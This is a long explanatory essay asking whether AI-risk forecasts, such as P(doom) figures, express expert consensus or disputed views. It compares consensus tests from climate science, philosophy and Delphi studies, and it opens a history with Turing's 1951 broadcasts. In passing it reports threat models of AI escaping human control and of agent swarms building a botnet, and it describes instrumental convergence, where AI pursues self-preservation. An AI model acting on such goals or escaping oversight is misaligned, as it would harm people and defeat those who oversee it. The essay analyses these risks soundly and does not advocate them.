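# Were Past Predictions of AI Risk Consensus Views or Contested Forecasts?

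## What a forecast of AI risk is, and what it means to call one settled

Forecasts of AI risk are claims about harm that artificial intelligence may cause, from cyberattacks and engineered diseases to human extinction. They are almost as old as the computer. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that control would one day pass from people to machines. Within ten years Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them, as Veiga recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story. Researchers, company executives, trained forecasters and campaigners now make such forecasts, often giving only a percentage.

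In September 2026 these percentages were widely reported, after people inside the AI laboratories warned in public that the technology might kill everyone and one of them resigned over it. Readers with no background in the field had to work out whether this was the settled view of experts, and whether experts had held it before. Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of when a catastrophe might happen and no consensus on how likely it is. Richard Hanania, an American political writer, takes an outsider's perspective and writes that you can probably trust experts when they have reached a consensus, but that this field "can't agree on anything". He cites a survey that asked researchers for the probability of human extinction or extreme disempowerment, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's power over its own future. A quarter answered 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and a quarter answered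 25% or more, some of them 100%.

Hanania's rule is reasonable, but the word "anything" is too broad. His figures are all estimates of how probable the disaster is, and experts who disagree widely about that may still agree on other questions.

### The parts of a forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades measuring the accuracy of expert predictions, noticed early that many experts speak too vaguely to be held to account. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of a claim that an imaginary country's economy "may soon be facing a currency crisis". Nobody could show this claim to be wrong, because the speaker has defined neither "crisis" nor "soon". Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline.

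A complete forecast has four parts: an event, a date or condition, a probability, and a reason. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes an example from outside AI risk, in which a forecasting system built by the company FutureSearch assessed a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. The event was a halving of the rate of colds in the United States, the date was 2040, and the probability was 7%. The system gave four reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's schedule leaves little time for trials, few people will use a nasal spray every day against a mild illness, and the United States does not track colds well enough to verify a halving. A reader can dispute any of these reasons separately.

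Published forecasts of AI risk seldom arrive in such good order. Take the numbers in circulation for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and whose work underlies modern neural networks:

- Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, give him a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades.
- International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, from September 2026, has him calling a 10% chance within one decade not unreasonable.
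- *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50%, with no date beside the figure.

These figures differ by a factor of five. He may have changed his mind to some extent, but the figures also cover different periods and may describe different events, so nobody can tell how much he did without the missing parts.

Conditions cause similar trouble. Someone who expects governments to halt the technology can give a high probability to a forecast that includes "if we keep building it" and a low one to the same forecast without that condition.

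The reason for a forecast matters as much as the number, because it lets an outsider judge whether the number deserves any weight. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in 2026. They argue that a probability can be justified to a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgment. Insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases to count for extinction by AI. Astronomers estimating the risk of an asteroid strike can also use deduction from a trusted physical theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no comparable theory of AI catastrophe exists. They think personal judgment, the remaining option, is too weak a basis for costly public policy. They don't object to quantified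 forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises an expert forecasting panel.

Their argument is about how far to trust a number, and it doesn't settle whether experts agree on it. A whole field could agree on 10% with little basis for it. Two people can also give the same figure and mean different things by it. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the figure into four component probabilities, and very different values for the four can produce the same result.

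### Capability, harm and two terms of art

Capability forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, and harm forecasts are about the damage that will follow.

Surveys of researchers often ask when AI will reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other surveys use different thresholds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. AI could reach that threshold while human plumbers were still cheaper than robots, so a forecast date for one threshold should not be taken as a date for the other.

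The best-known shorthand for a harm forecast is P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control. In practice, Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone can therefore put "doom" at 25% and extinction below 5% without contradicting themselves. Most quoted values also lack a date.

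A forecast of harm usually includes a forecast of capability. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to build a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that would endanger the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Newsbeast's *Μπορεί η AI να γίνει η αιτία της καταστροφής του ανθρώπινου είδους;*, a Greek summary of a Guardian article on whether AI could destroy humanity, reports two objections to different parts of this forecast. The AI critic Gary Marcus doubted the capability because a British government evaluation had found that one of Anthropic's advanced models could break unaided only into small, poorly defended systems. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, doubted the harm because the internet is not one system and traffic can flow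 around a damaged part. If Woodward is right, AI agents could build such a botnet without endangering the whole internet.

### One sentence, five disagreements

Experts can accept some parts of the following sentence and reject others: "There is a 10% probability that before 2050 AI systems will escape human control and cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, and governments should make preventing this a priority." The event and date in it come almost word for word from a poll of 50 researchers and experts that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet ran in autumn 2026. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are split over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe") summarises the poll.

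- Whether the danger is possible at all. Few experts deny this flatly, though others sometimes report them as doing so. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at "a confident 0%". In the remark that Scribner quotes, LeCun calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is a low probability and not a denial. He may have shifted between the two, or someone may have rounded him down.
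- How probable it is. Here the split is widest. In the Swedish poll three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a further group thought that too little is known for any estimate.
- When it would come. "We are very far away," the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, in the same week that the departing Anthropic researcher spoke of the end of the decade. The choice of date can move a number a long way even for one forecaster. Harford reports on a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters: they put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.
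- By what mechanism. The sentence specifies escape from control. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, ranks five routes to disaster in an article that Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises, and he finds the most plausible to be slow self-destruction by humans, through lost jobs, misinformation and political polarisation that AI makes worse. Many others worry chiefly about people using AI as a weapon. Either position allows real alarm about AI together with a low probability for this particular sentence.
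- Whether it deserves attention. Etzioni says that if he had to choose between worrying about an escaped AI and an escaped virus, he would worry about the virus. In Field's survey 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

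That overlap makes sense because a person can think the danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it. Field's evidence therefore suggests more agreement that AI risk deserves attention than Hanania's percentiles do. But the evidence is thin because about 10% of the 1,090 people Field wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI-safety fellowship.

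A yes-or-no question leaves the forecast unclear. The Conversation, an online outlet for articles by academics, asked five experts (Snoswell and colleagues) "does AI pose an existential risk?", and three said no. Because the question included no date or threshold, a "no" could mean that the risk was impossible, improbable, distant or less pressing than other things.

### Settled, disputed and unexamined

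Three terms describe the state of opinion about a forecast at the time somebody makes it:

- A forecast is settled if nearly all of a named expert population give compatible answers.
- It is disputed if sizeable parts of that population give incompatible answers.
- It is unexamined if most of the population have formed or published no opinion.

All three need a named population, because a forecast can be settled in one group and disputed in another. The expert population might be authors at machine-learning conferences, trained forecasters, or staff at AI companies. All three also apply to one part of a forecast at a time, as the five disagreements show. Numerical tests are needed to define how many people make up "nearly all" and how far apart two probabilities can be and still count as compatible.

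Disputed forecasts often look settled by the time they reach the public, usually because they are reported as an average. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns against building superintelligence with current methods, cites a survey of AI researchers and says that the median view is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Scher did say "median", but a median is the middle of a range of estimates, and a listener who takes it as the view of the whole field misses the people at 1% and the people at 50%. If the survey question also covered disempowerment, as the one that Hanania cites did, Scher's description also leaves out part of what the researchers were estimating.

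Unexamined forecasts are harder to spot because they leave little written record. When several hundred experts sign a warning and nobody organises a reply, the silence of the rest can look like agreement. When a field publishes almost nothing about a danger for thirty years, it can look as if researchers considered the danger and rejected it. Often, most people in the field had never thought hard about the question.

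Field's survey gives the best measure of how common this is. He asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the argument that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Much of the case for extinction risk depends on this argument. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of it, as had 70% of academics. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but his table shows that 37% knew at least a little about it.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.

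These same people still answered the questions about whether the risks are overstated. This is a weakness of polling, since the answers can look like a dispute, or even a consensus, on a question the respondents have not examined. Field also found that the respondents least familiar with the basic concepts were the least concerned, and he concludes that explaining those concepts more clearly would help. He may be right, but it is equally possible that people who already worry are the ones who read the literature, and a single survey of this kind cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

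In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) writes that he had actively resisted thinking about the subject, partly for fear of the moral duties he might face if the warnings convinced him. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction. Gowers, who claims no expertise in AI, now says he offered little beyond the first objections that occur to anyone, which people who had studied the matter already had replies to. Anyone who had classed him as a sceptic that year would have been right about his leaning but would have greatly overestimated how much thought he had given it.

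By contrast, the people in the Swedish poll who said that nobody knows enough to estimate the risk had considered the question and concluded that no number is justified. That conclusion conflicts with an answer of 70%, so they count as disagreeing with the forecast.

Inconclusive research, like silence, can be misread as evidence that a risk is low. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of tests for dangerous properties in current models, rates the plausibility of loss of control as "weak", but attributes the rating to immature testing rather than to a finding that the risk is low.

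### Whether it came true

A forecast is resolved when it becomes clear whether the predicted event happened. At any time, a forecast has come true, has failed, is still open, or cannot be checked.

Amodei's botnet warning is still open. Its deadline falls somewhere between March and September 2027, and as Veiga reports it, the warning applies only if companies don't give more time to safeguards. If they do and nothing happens, the forecast has not failed, because its condition was not met. Turing's 1951 prediction is also open. It has no deadline, so it cannot fail and will stay open unless it comes true.

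Forecasts of human extinction are hard to settle by setting a deadline and waiting, a method Harford drily calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, and survival past the deadline would not refute someone who gave extinction a 10% chance, since that person thought survival nine times as likely. Newsbeast reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, goes further and argues that nobody can currently verify or falsify such scenarios scientifically. The project in Harford's article partly gets around the problem by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe and which may provide evidence about the larger risk. How much evidence they provide depends on whether small and large AI disasters have the same causes, which is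 disputed.

Whether experts agreed on a forecast is a separate question from whether it came true. If 95 of 100 named experts say in some year that a certain capability is at least fifty years off, and it arrives in eight, the forecast was settled but wrong. If the 100 instead divide evenly over whether an AI system will cause a billion pounds of damage within five years, and one does, the forecast that it would happen came true but was still disputed when it was made. The outcome alone doesn't establish whether the half who said yes had good reasons or should be trusted next time.

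## Criteria for calling a forecast settled or disputed

Calling a forecast settled means claiming that "nearly all" of some group gave "compatible" answers, but neither term has a numerical threshold. Other fields have needed more exact criteria because governments, courts and doctors act on expert agreement. Climate researchers have counted papers and graded evidence, philosophers have asked what kind of agreement deserves trust, and medical researchers have set the percentage of a panel that must agree. They designed these tests mostly for claims about how the world is, and the tests work less well for a forecast such as "10% by 2050".

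### Counting papers

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined whether official statements on climate change hid dissent among scientists. She sorted 928 abstracts, published in refereed journals between 1993 and 2003, into six groups: explicit endorsement of the view that humans are warming the climate, studies of impacts, proposals for mitigation, work on methods, studies of ancient climates, and rejection of the view. She counted the first three groups as accepting the view, assuming that someone who studies the effects of man-made warming believes in it. Those groups made up 75% of the abstracts. The other 25% took no position, and none rejected the view.

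Small choices matter in a count like this. Oreskes's essay in *Science* gave her search phrase as "climate change", which the journal's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) changed to the narrower "global climate change". Benny Peiser, a critic, searched the same database and reported several abstracts that rejected or doubted the consensus. According to Skeptical Science, he retracted his criticism after others examined the papers and found that they endorsed the consensus or only reviewed other work. Skeptical Science isn't a neutral source, since its volunteers produced the next, larger count.

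That count comes from Cook and colleagues (2013), *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They collected 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 and graded each on a seven-step scale, from explicitly stating that humans cause most of the warming to explicitly stating that they cause less than half. Two raters graded each abstract without seeing the authors or the journal. They disagreed on the level of endorsement in 33% of cases at first and in 16% after comparing their reasons, and a third person decided the rest. Of the abstracts, 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% called the cause uncertain and 66.4% took no position.

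The headline figure of 97.1% is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position, so it leaves out two-thirds of the sample. Cook and colleagues defend this by arguing that scientists seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts. They also wrote to 8,547 authors, and 1,200 replied and graded their own papers in full. The share of these papers with no position was 62.5% when graded by abstract and 35.5% when graded by their authors. Of the papers that took a position by the authors' grading, 97.2% endorsed human causation. These results give the argument some support, but they are not conclusive because only 14% of the authors replied.

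A critique that Ikon London Magazine reposted (a poor source, though the arithmetic is right) counts only the 64 abstracts that Cook's data file lists as stating that humans cause most of the warming, which is 0.5% of the sample. The same papers yield 97%, 33% or 0.5%, depending on how much an abstract must say and whether abstracts that take no position are counted. Cook's and Oreskes's counts differ in the same way. Cook's team graded the papers that matched Oreskes's search and put endorsement at 28%, while she put it at 75%. Neither Cook's team nor Oreskes found a rejection among them, and that result is the most robust because it doesn't depend on how abstracts that take no position are treated.

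Someone counting AI papers could infer much less from silence. A paper that never mentions extinction may come from someone who rejects the danger, takes it for granted or, as Field's survey suggests is common, has barely examined it. Finding out which would require asking the authors, as Cook's team did. Two-thirds of the climate abstracts were silent about a view that their authors mostly held, so silence in most papers doesn't show that a forecast is unexamined.

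*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the academic literature on existential risk from AI but does not count opinions. The researchers searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, read the remaining 188 abstracts, kept 110 papers for closer study and then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, leaving 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper to see how it defines AI and risk, how it treats time and probability, and what social and economic conditions it assumes.

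They found a fragmented literature with bold claims that often lacked support, a habit of describing AI in human terms, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They were judging the quality of the arguments, and they want attention to shift towards how AI is embedded in society now. Their method could not show what share of AI researchers think catastrophe likely, because they kept only papers that focus mainly on existential risk. A count on Cook's model would also need papers with no stated position on that risk. They also excluded blogs, books and commentaries, where much of the debate takes place.

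Bareis and colleagues found only one comparable work, a conceptual study of definitions of general intelligence that covers a small set of papers. They were looking for studies of assumptions, not tallies of positions, so a count like Cook's may exist that they had no reason to mention. If none exists, one reason may be that few papers on image recognition or language modelling state a probability of catastrophe that a rater could grade.

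### Grading evidence and agreement apart

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has hundreds of authors who must describe uncertainty in the same way. Their rules for the assessment completed in 2014 come from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. (This Field is the climate scientist Christopher Field, not the one who surveyed AI experts.)

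An author team starts by grading the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It separately grades agreement as low, medium or high. From these two grades the team may derive a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Confidence is a judgment of how sound a finding is, and readers should not take it for a probability. If the evidence supports a number, the team can also state a likelihood, for which the IPCC has fixed terms:

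| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A coin toss shows why confidence and likelihood are separate scales. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might also say 50%, but Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A team should give a likelihood for an event only if its confidence is high or very high. When the processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them, it should not assign a confidence level either, and should report only its grades for evidence and agreement.

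Under these rules, the rating for human extinction by AI would probably be "limited evidence, low agreement", with no percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. IPCC authors could still cover the subject, since Mastrandrea and colleagues urge them to describe outcomes of low probability and large consequence, in words if numbers aren't possible. They also urge them to grade causes and effects separately when one finding is conditional on another. For AI, this would mean grading "someone builds a system that people can't control" separately from "such a system causes extinction", which few published values of P(doom) do.

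Some of the other advice applies here too. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so each member should write down an estimate before any discussion. Wording also matters, because people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. But the likelihood terms are poorly suited to catastrophes. A 10% chance of human extinction counts as "very unlikely", and a reader who saw only those words might well miss the alarm the forecaster meant to convey.

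### Agreement that deserves trust

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, sets a much stricter standard. He wants a way for outsiders to recognise scientific claims that will never be overturned. In *What is future-proof science?* (Vickers 2022), he advises them to look only at the state of scientific opinion, since they can't assess the evidence itself. He gives two criteria in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to state the claim without hedging and, if prompted, to call it an established fact. Their community must also be large, international and diverse in its perspectives.

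Vickers holds that no claim in the history of science that met both criteria has been overturned. One of his cases is continental drift, which geologists accepted before any instrument could measure the continents' movement, and which measurements later confirmed. This record depends partly on judgment. Nobody polled most of the scientific communities of the past, so a historian has to estimate whether they had reached 95%, and may be readier to say they had when the claim survived. It is also unclear how much diversity is enough, or which scientists are "relevant". Vickers has since worked on measuring agreement, and *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) sets out a new method for doing so.

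The philosopher Boaz Miller thinks that a headcount can't be enough, however high, because people agree for many reasons. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that agreement points to knowledge only when knowledge is the best explanation of it, and he describes three conditions that help to rule out other explanations:

- Social calibration. The people who agree must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. At a United Nations conference on population in Cairo in 1994, delegates from many countries agreed on a text while reading phrases such as "women's empowerment" in different ways. Miller doesn't count that as shared knowledge.
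- Apparent consilience of evidence. Different kinds of evidence must seem to support the same conclusion.
- Social diversity. The agreement must extend across groups with different interests. If every study showed that passive smoking is harmless and tobacco companies had paid for all of them, the varied evidence would not be enough.

Miller also gives an example of experts who staged a consensus. In 1956, leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that hid their serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. A joint statement can therefore be poor evidence of what its signatories think.

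Miller rejects the philosopher Aviezer Tucker's view that a consensus must be free of all dissent, and points out that a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS although there is plainly a consensus that it does. He is cautious about opinion polls. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, he reports the sociologist Steve Fuller's objection that people in a survey may understand the question differently, and that rewording it can change how much agreement there seems to be. Fuller calls this accidental consensus.

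Most current agreement about P(doom) would fail Miller's conditions. People who give the same number may have different events in mind, so calibration is missing. Consilience is hard to obtain, because the evidence for catastrophe is mainly argument and small-scale tests, and there are no smaller extinctions to study. By Miller's conditions, the agreement therefore adds little to the reasons each person already had, though this does not mean the 10% is wrong.

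### The cut-offs of Delphi panels

Medical researchers often have to decide questions without trials, such as which symptoms a diagnosis should include. Many use a Delphi study, in which experts separately rate a list of statements, see how the group answered and rate them again, usually over two or three rounds. In 2025, some researchers ran one on the risks of AI.

There is no standard cut-off for consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviewed 287 studies, 81% of which defined consensus by a percentage of agreement. The most common cut-offs were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49). These percentages aren't all comparable, because some researchers count only identical ratings and others combine neighbouring points on the scale. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes one review with cut-offs from 20% to 100% and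 another, of 100 studies, that found 11 statistical definitions of consensus.

Better-designed studies consider disagreement as well as agreement. *An Instrument to Measure Maturity of Integrated Care* used a nine-point scale divided into irrelevant, equivocal and relevant bands. Its researchers accepted a statement if more than 75% of ratings fell in the same band as the median and fewer than 15% fell in the opposing band. A statement with 80% support would therefore fail if 16% of ratings fell in the opposing band. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* used a small panel and a stricter threshold of 85% agreement. The researchers put statements with 70–85% agreement through another round and published whatever still fell short as areas of divergence.

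A Delphi study encourages agreement as well as measuring it, because participants see the group's answer and can move towards it. That suits a hospital that needs one guideline, but first-round ratings may be more informative than final ones about what experts thought.

### Ten answers, several verdicts

Later observation can show which of two geologists was right about continental drift, but it can't show whether a 5% or a 10% chance of extinction was correct. Two experts who give those figures may agree about every mechanism and differ only in caution. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days to which they gave a 30% chance, but there is no such series for extinction. A forecast of extinction can also change the outcome, because the danger shrinks if the warning frightens governments into acting, whereas agreement among geologists has no effect on whether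 continents move.

Vickers's test fits probability forecasts especially badly, because he asks for an unhedged claim and a probability is a hedge. To apply any of these tests, someone first has to turn the probabilities into statements that people can accept or reject, such as "the risk is above 1%". Whether a forecast counts as settled then depends heavily on the statement chosen.

Suppose ten experts give these values of P(doom), all for the same event and date: 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%. The median is 7.5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 16.8%, more than twice as high, because the one answer of 90% pulls it up. The middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 20%, and the full range is 0% to 90%. Seven of the ten put the risk above 1%, and three put it above 10%.

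| Test | Statement | Who accepts it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 70% | The risk is above 1% | 7 of 10 | Consensus |
| Delphi, 70% | The risk is 10% or lower | 7 of 10 | Consensus |
| Delphi, 75% | The risk is above 1% | 7 of 10 | No consensus |
| Delphi, 75% | The risk is at least 1% | 8 of 10 | Consensus |
| Delphi, 85% | The risk is at least 1% | 8 of 10 | No consensus |
| Vickers, 95% | The risk is above zero | 9 of 10 | No consensus |

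With a 70% threshold for agreement, the panel agrees that the risk is above 1% and also that it is 10% or lower. A newspaper could then report that experts put the risk between 1% and 10%, although only four of the ten do. With a 75% threshold, the result depends on whether the question says "above 1%" or "at least 1%", because one person answered exactly 1%. With a 95% threshold, one sceptic in ten is enough to prevent agreement that the danger exists, though Vickers would reject a panel of ten as far too small.

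Other tests give different results. If the organisers had written to thirty people and twenty had declined, Cook's method would exclude those twenty, so the share putting the risk above 1% would be 70%, compared with 23% of everyone asked. IPCC authors would grade agreement on the probability as low and might not give a number. If they did, the median of 7.5% would count as "very unlikely" and the mean of 16.8% as "unlikely".

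Any cut-off is a convention, but some suit forecasts better than others. A 70% rule is too loose if it allows a panel to agree on a range that most of its members reject. The rule that also limits the opposition is a better model for forecasts. Whoever applies it could fix the threshold before seeing the answers, to avoid choosing one that gives the result they want. A forecast would then be settled if at least 90% of respondents are on the same side of the threshold, disputed if at least 20% are on each side, and unexamined if most of the population has no answer. A majority between 80% and 90% would be only a strong leaning.

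By this convention, the ten experts have settled that the risk is above zero and below 50%, since nine of ten accept each statement. They dispute whether it is above 1% and whether it is above 10%. It would therefore be accurate to report either that these experts agree AI might end humanity or that they disagree about whether the chance is worth worrying about. The 90% and 20% figures are open to argument, but stating them makes clear what people are disagreeing about when they argue over consensus.

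### Who counts as an expert

Each of these percentages is a share of some group, and at least four groups could reasonably be asked about AI. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have never studied the arguments for catastrophe. Safety researchers have studied those arguments, but many entered the field because they were already concerned about the danger. Forecasters with measured records are practised at estimating probabilities, but their records come from questions with deadlines close enough to check. Social scientists know how governments, firms and armies behave, but few can judge what next year's models will do.

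The choice of which experts to count can reverse the result. Suppose that in the panel of ten, the five answers of 10% or more came from safety researchers and the five lower answers came from social scientists. The forecast "at least 10%" would be settled as true among the safety researchers, settled as false among the social scientists, and disputed in the panel as a whole.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of humanity being wiped out within ten years above 10%. Prospect, a British magazine, complained that journalists had hardly asked why these two should be believed, because they assumed that people who make the technology must know best. It quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington,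 who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She said reporters believe people from the industry too readily and ignore critics or label them sceptics. She wants many other kinds of expertise to count.

The assumption she attacks is partly right. Engineers at the large laboratories work with models before the public sees them, and they know what went wrong in training and which weaknesses disappeared from one version to the next. They probably have the best-informed view available of what models will be able to do in the next year or two. But as Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares stress, the companies train these systems without understanding their inner workings, which weakens the engineers' claim to know best where it would matter most.

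A harm forecast also depends on knowledge that AI engineers don't necessarily have. Woodward's objection to the botnet warning, for example, rested on how the internet is built. Whether AI could help someone start a pandemic is partly a question for biologists. Prospect gives an example from cognitive science, where very few researchers share Hinton's suspicion that present AI systems have some kind of awareness.

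Bender's demand fits the diversity conditions in both Vickers and Miller. Miller reports that the philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees, arguing that strict methods for assessing evidence can substitute for diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to be strict. That may be right where strict methods exist, as in drug trials. Nobody has such methods for estimating the probability of extinction, so the make-up of the group matters more here than in medicine.

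A drawback of widening the group is that not everyone in it will be answering the same question. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued in Prospect that regulating for a "future fantasy" loses sight of where power lies. His argument is about what governments should focus on, and he could hold that view whether the risk was 0.1% or 5%, so it would be a mistake to count him as giving a low estimate. For most purposes, it is better to report each group's answers separately and say what each group was asked.

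### Disagreement as a sign of immaturity

Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, think the disagreement is itself a reason for worry. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that roughly 100 of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. The three scientists who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research behind modern AI are split, whereby Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence and LeCun dismisses the danger.

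Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree like this about how a machine operates, so AI must be at an early stage, something like alchemy. In their view, a field's immaturity usually keeps people safe. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter couldn't have built a bomb. But companies can make AI systems more powerful without understanding them, so AI lacks this protection. They add that the disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and they advise readers to judge the arguments on each side.

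The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker than it looks. The figure of 100 out of 100 is a guess, not a poll result, and it concerns the effects of a thermonuclear war rather than its probability. The matching question for AI is whether a hostile system far more capable than humans would be dangerous if it escaped control, and experts might agree on that almost as well. If someone had asked the physicists for the probability of nuclear war within thirty years, they would very likely have disagreed, because understanding the bomb did not tell them what politicians and generals would do.

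Experts can disagree about a forecast in a mature field as well as in an immature one, so disagreement is limited evidence that a field is immature. Suppose, for illustration, that experts split over questions of this kind in 90% of immature fields and 60% of mature ones. A split would then multiply the odds of immaturity by only 1.5. The fact that AI's makers can't explain how their systems reach their answers is better evidence that the field is immature, and a reader who accepts this learns little more from the disagreement.

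Immature understanding can support either side. If nobody understands these systems well enough to call them safe, perhaps nobody understands them well enough to say that they will kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same ignorance as Yudkowsky and Soares, but they conclude that the probabilities can't justify costly policy, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that companies shouldn't keep building. They disagree about who has to prove their case while the technology advances, and counting experts can't settle that.

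Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a lack of consensus is not evidence that things are fine. If three in ten engineers thought a bridge might collapse, the other seven's disagreement would not make it safe, and it would be sensible to look at what the three had found.

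## What the written record shows about predictions from 1950 to 2014

The British AI researcher Donald Michie polled his colleagues in 1972, but hardly anyone repeated the exercise before the 2000s. For most of this period, the evidence of what experts thought comes from what they published, which was articles, books, replies to them and a few committee reports. This evidence can't show whether a view met a 90% threshold, because nobody knows how many people agreed or disagreed without writing it down. It does show what each author claimed, who replied, and whether the reply addressed the claim. Replies often didn't, so there could be a loud controversy around a prediction even when almost nobody discussed the prediction itself.

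### Turing on the radio

Turing spoke about the future of machines in two BBC broadcasts in 1951. In one, on 15 May, he said that a thinking machine might think better than people, who would feel humbled as a species even if they could control it by switching off the power at the right moments. He thought that if this danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In the other, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), given on a discussion programme from Manchester, he assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He said that such machines wouldn't die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon outstrip human powers, so people should expect them to take control at some stage.

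As a forecast this is thin. Turing gave no probability, and he reached his conclusion from a premise that he asked people to grant.

The best-documented quarrel over Turing's views took place in 1949 and was mostly about whether machines could think. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) describes how the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson attacked the idea of thinking machines in a public lecture that June. *The Times* reported Jefferson's view that no machine would write a sonnet out of emotions it felt. Turing told the paper that he saw no reason why a machine shouldn't eventually compete on equal terms in any field of the intellect, and added that another machine would be the best judge of a machine's sonnet. A Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, wrote in to urge responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing. The *British Medical Journal* supposed that Turing had not meant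 his remarks too seriously. In 1952 the philosopher Wolfe Mays published a hostile reply to Turing's 1950 paper on machine thought. Mays said the journal *Mind* had rejected his reply as too polemical.

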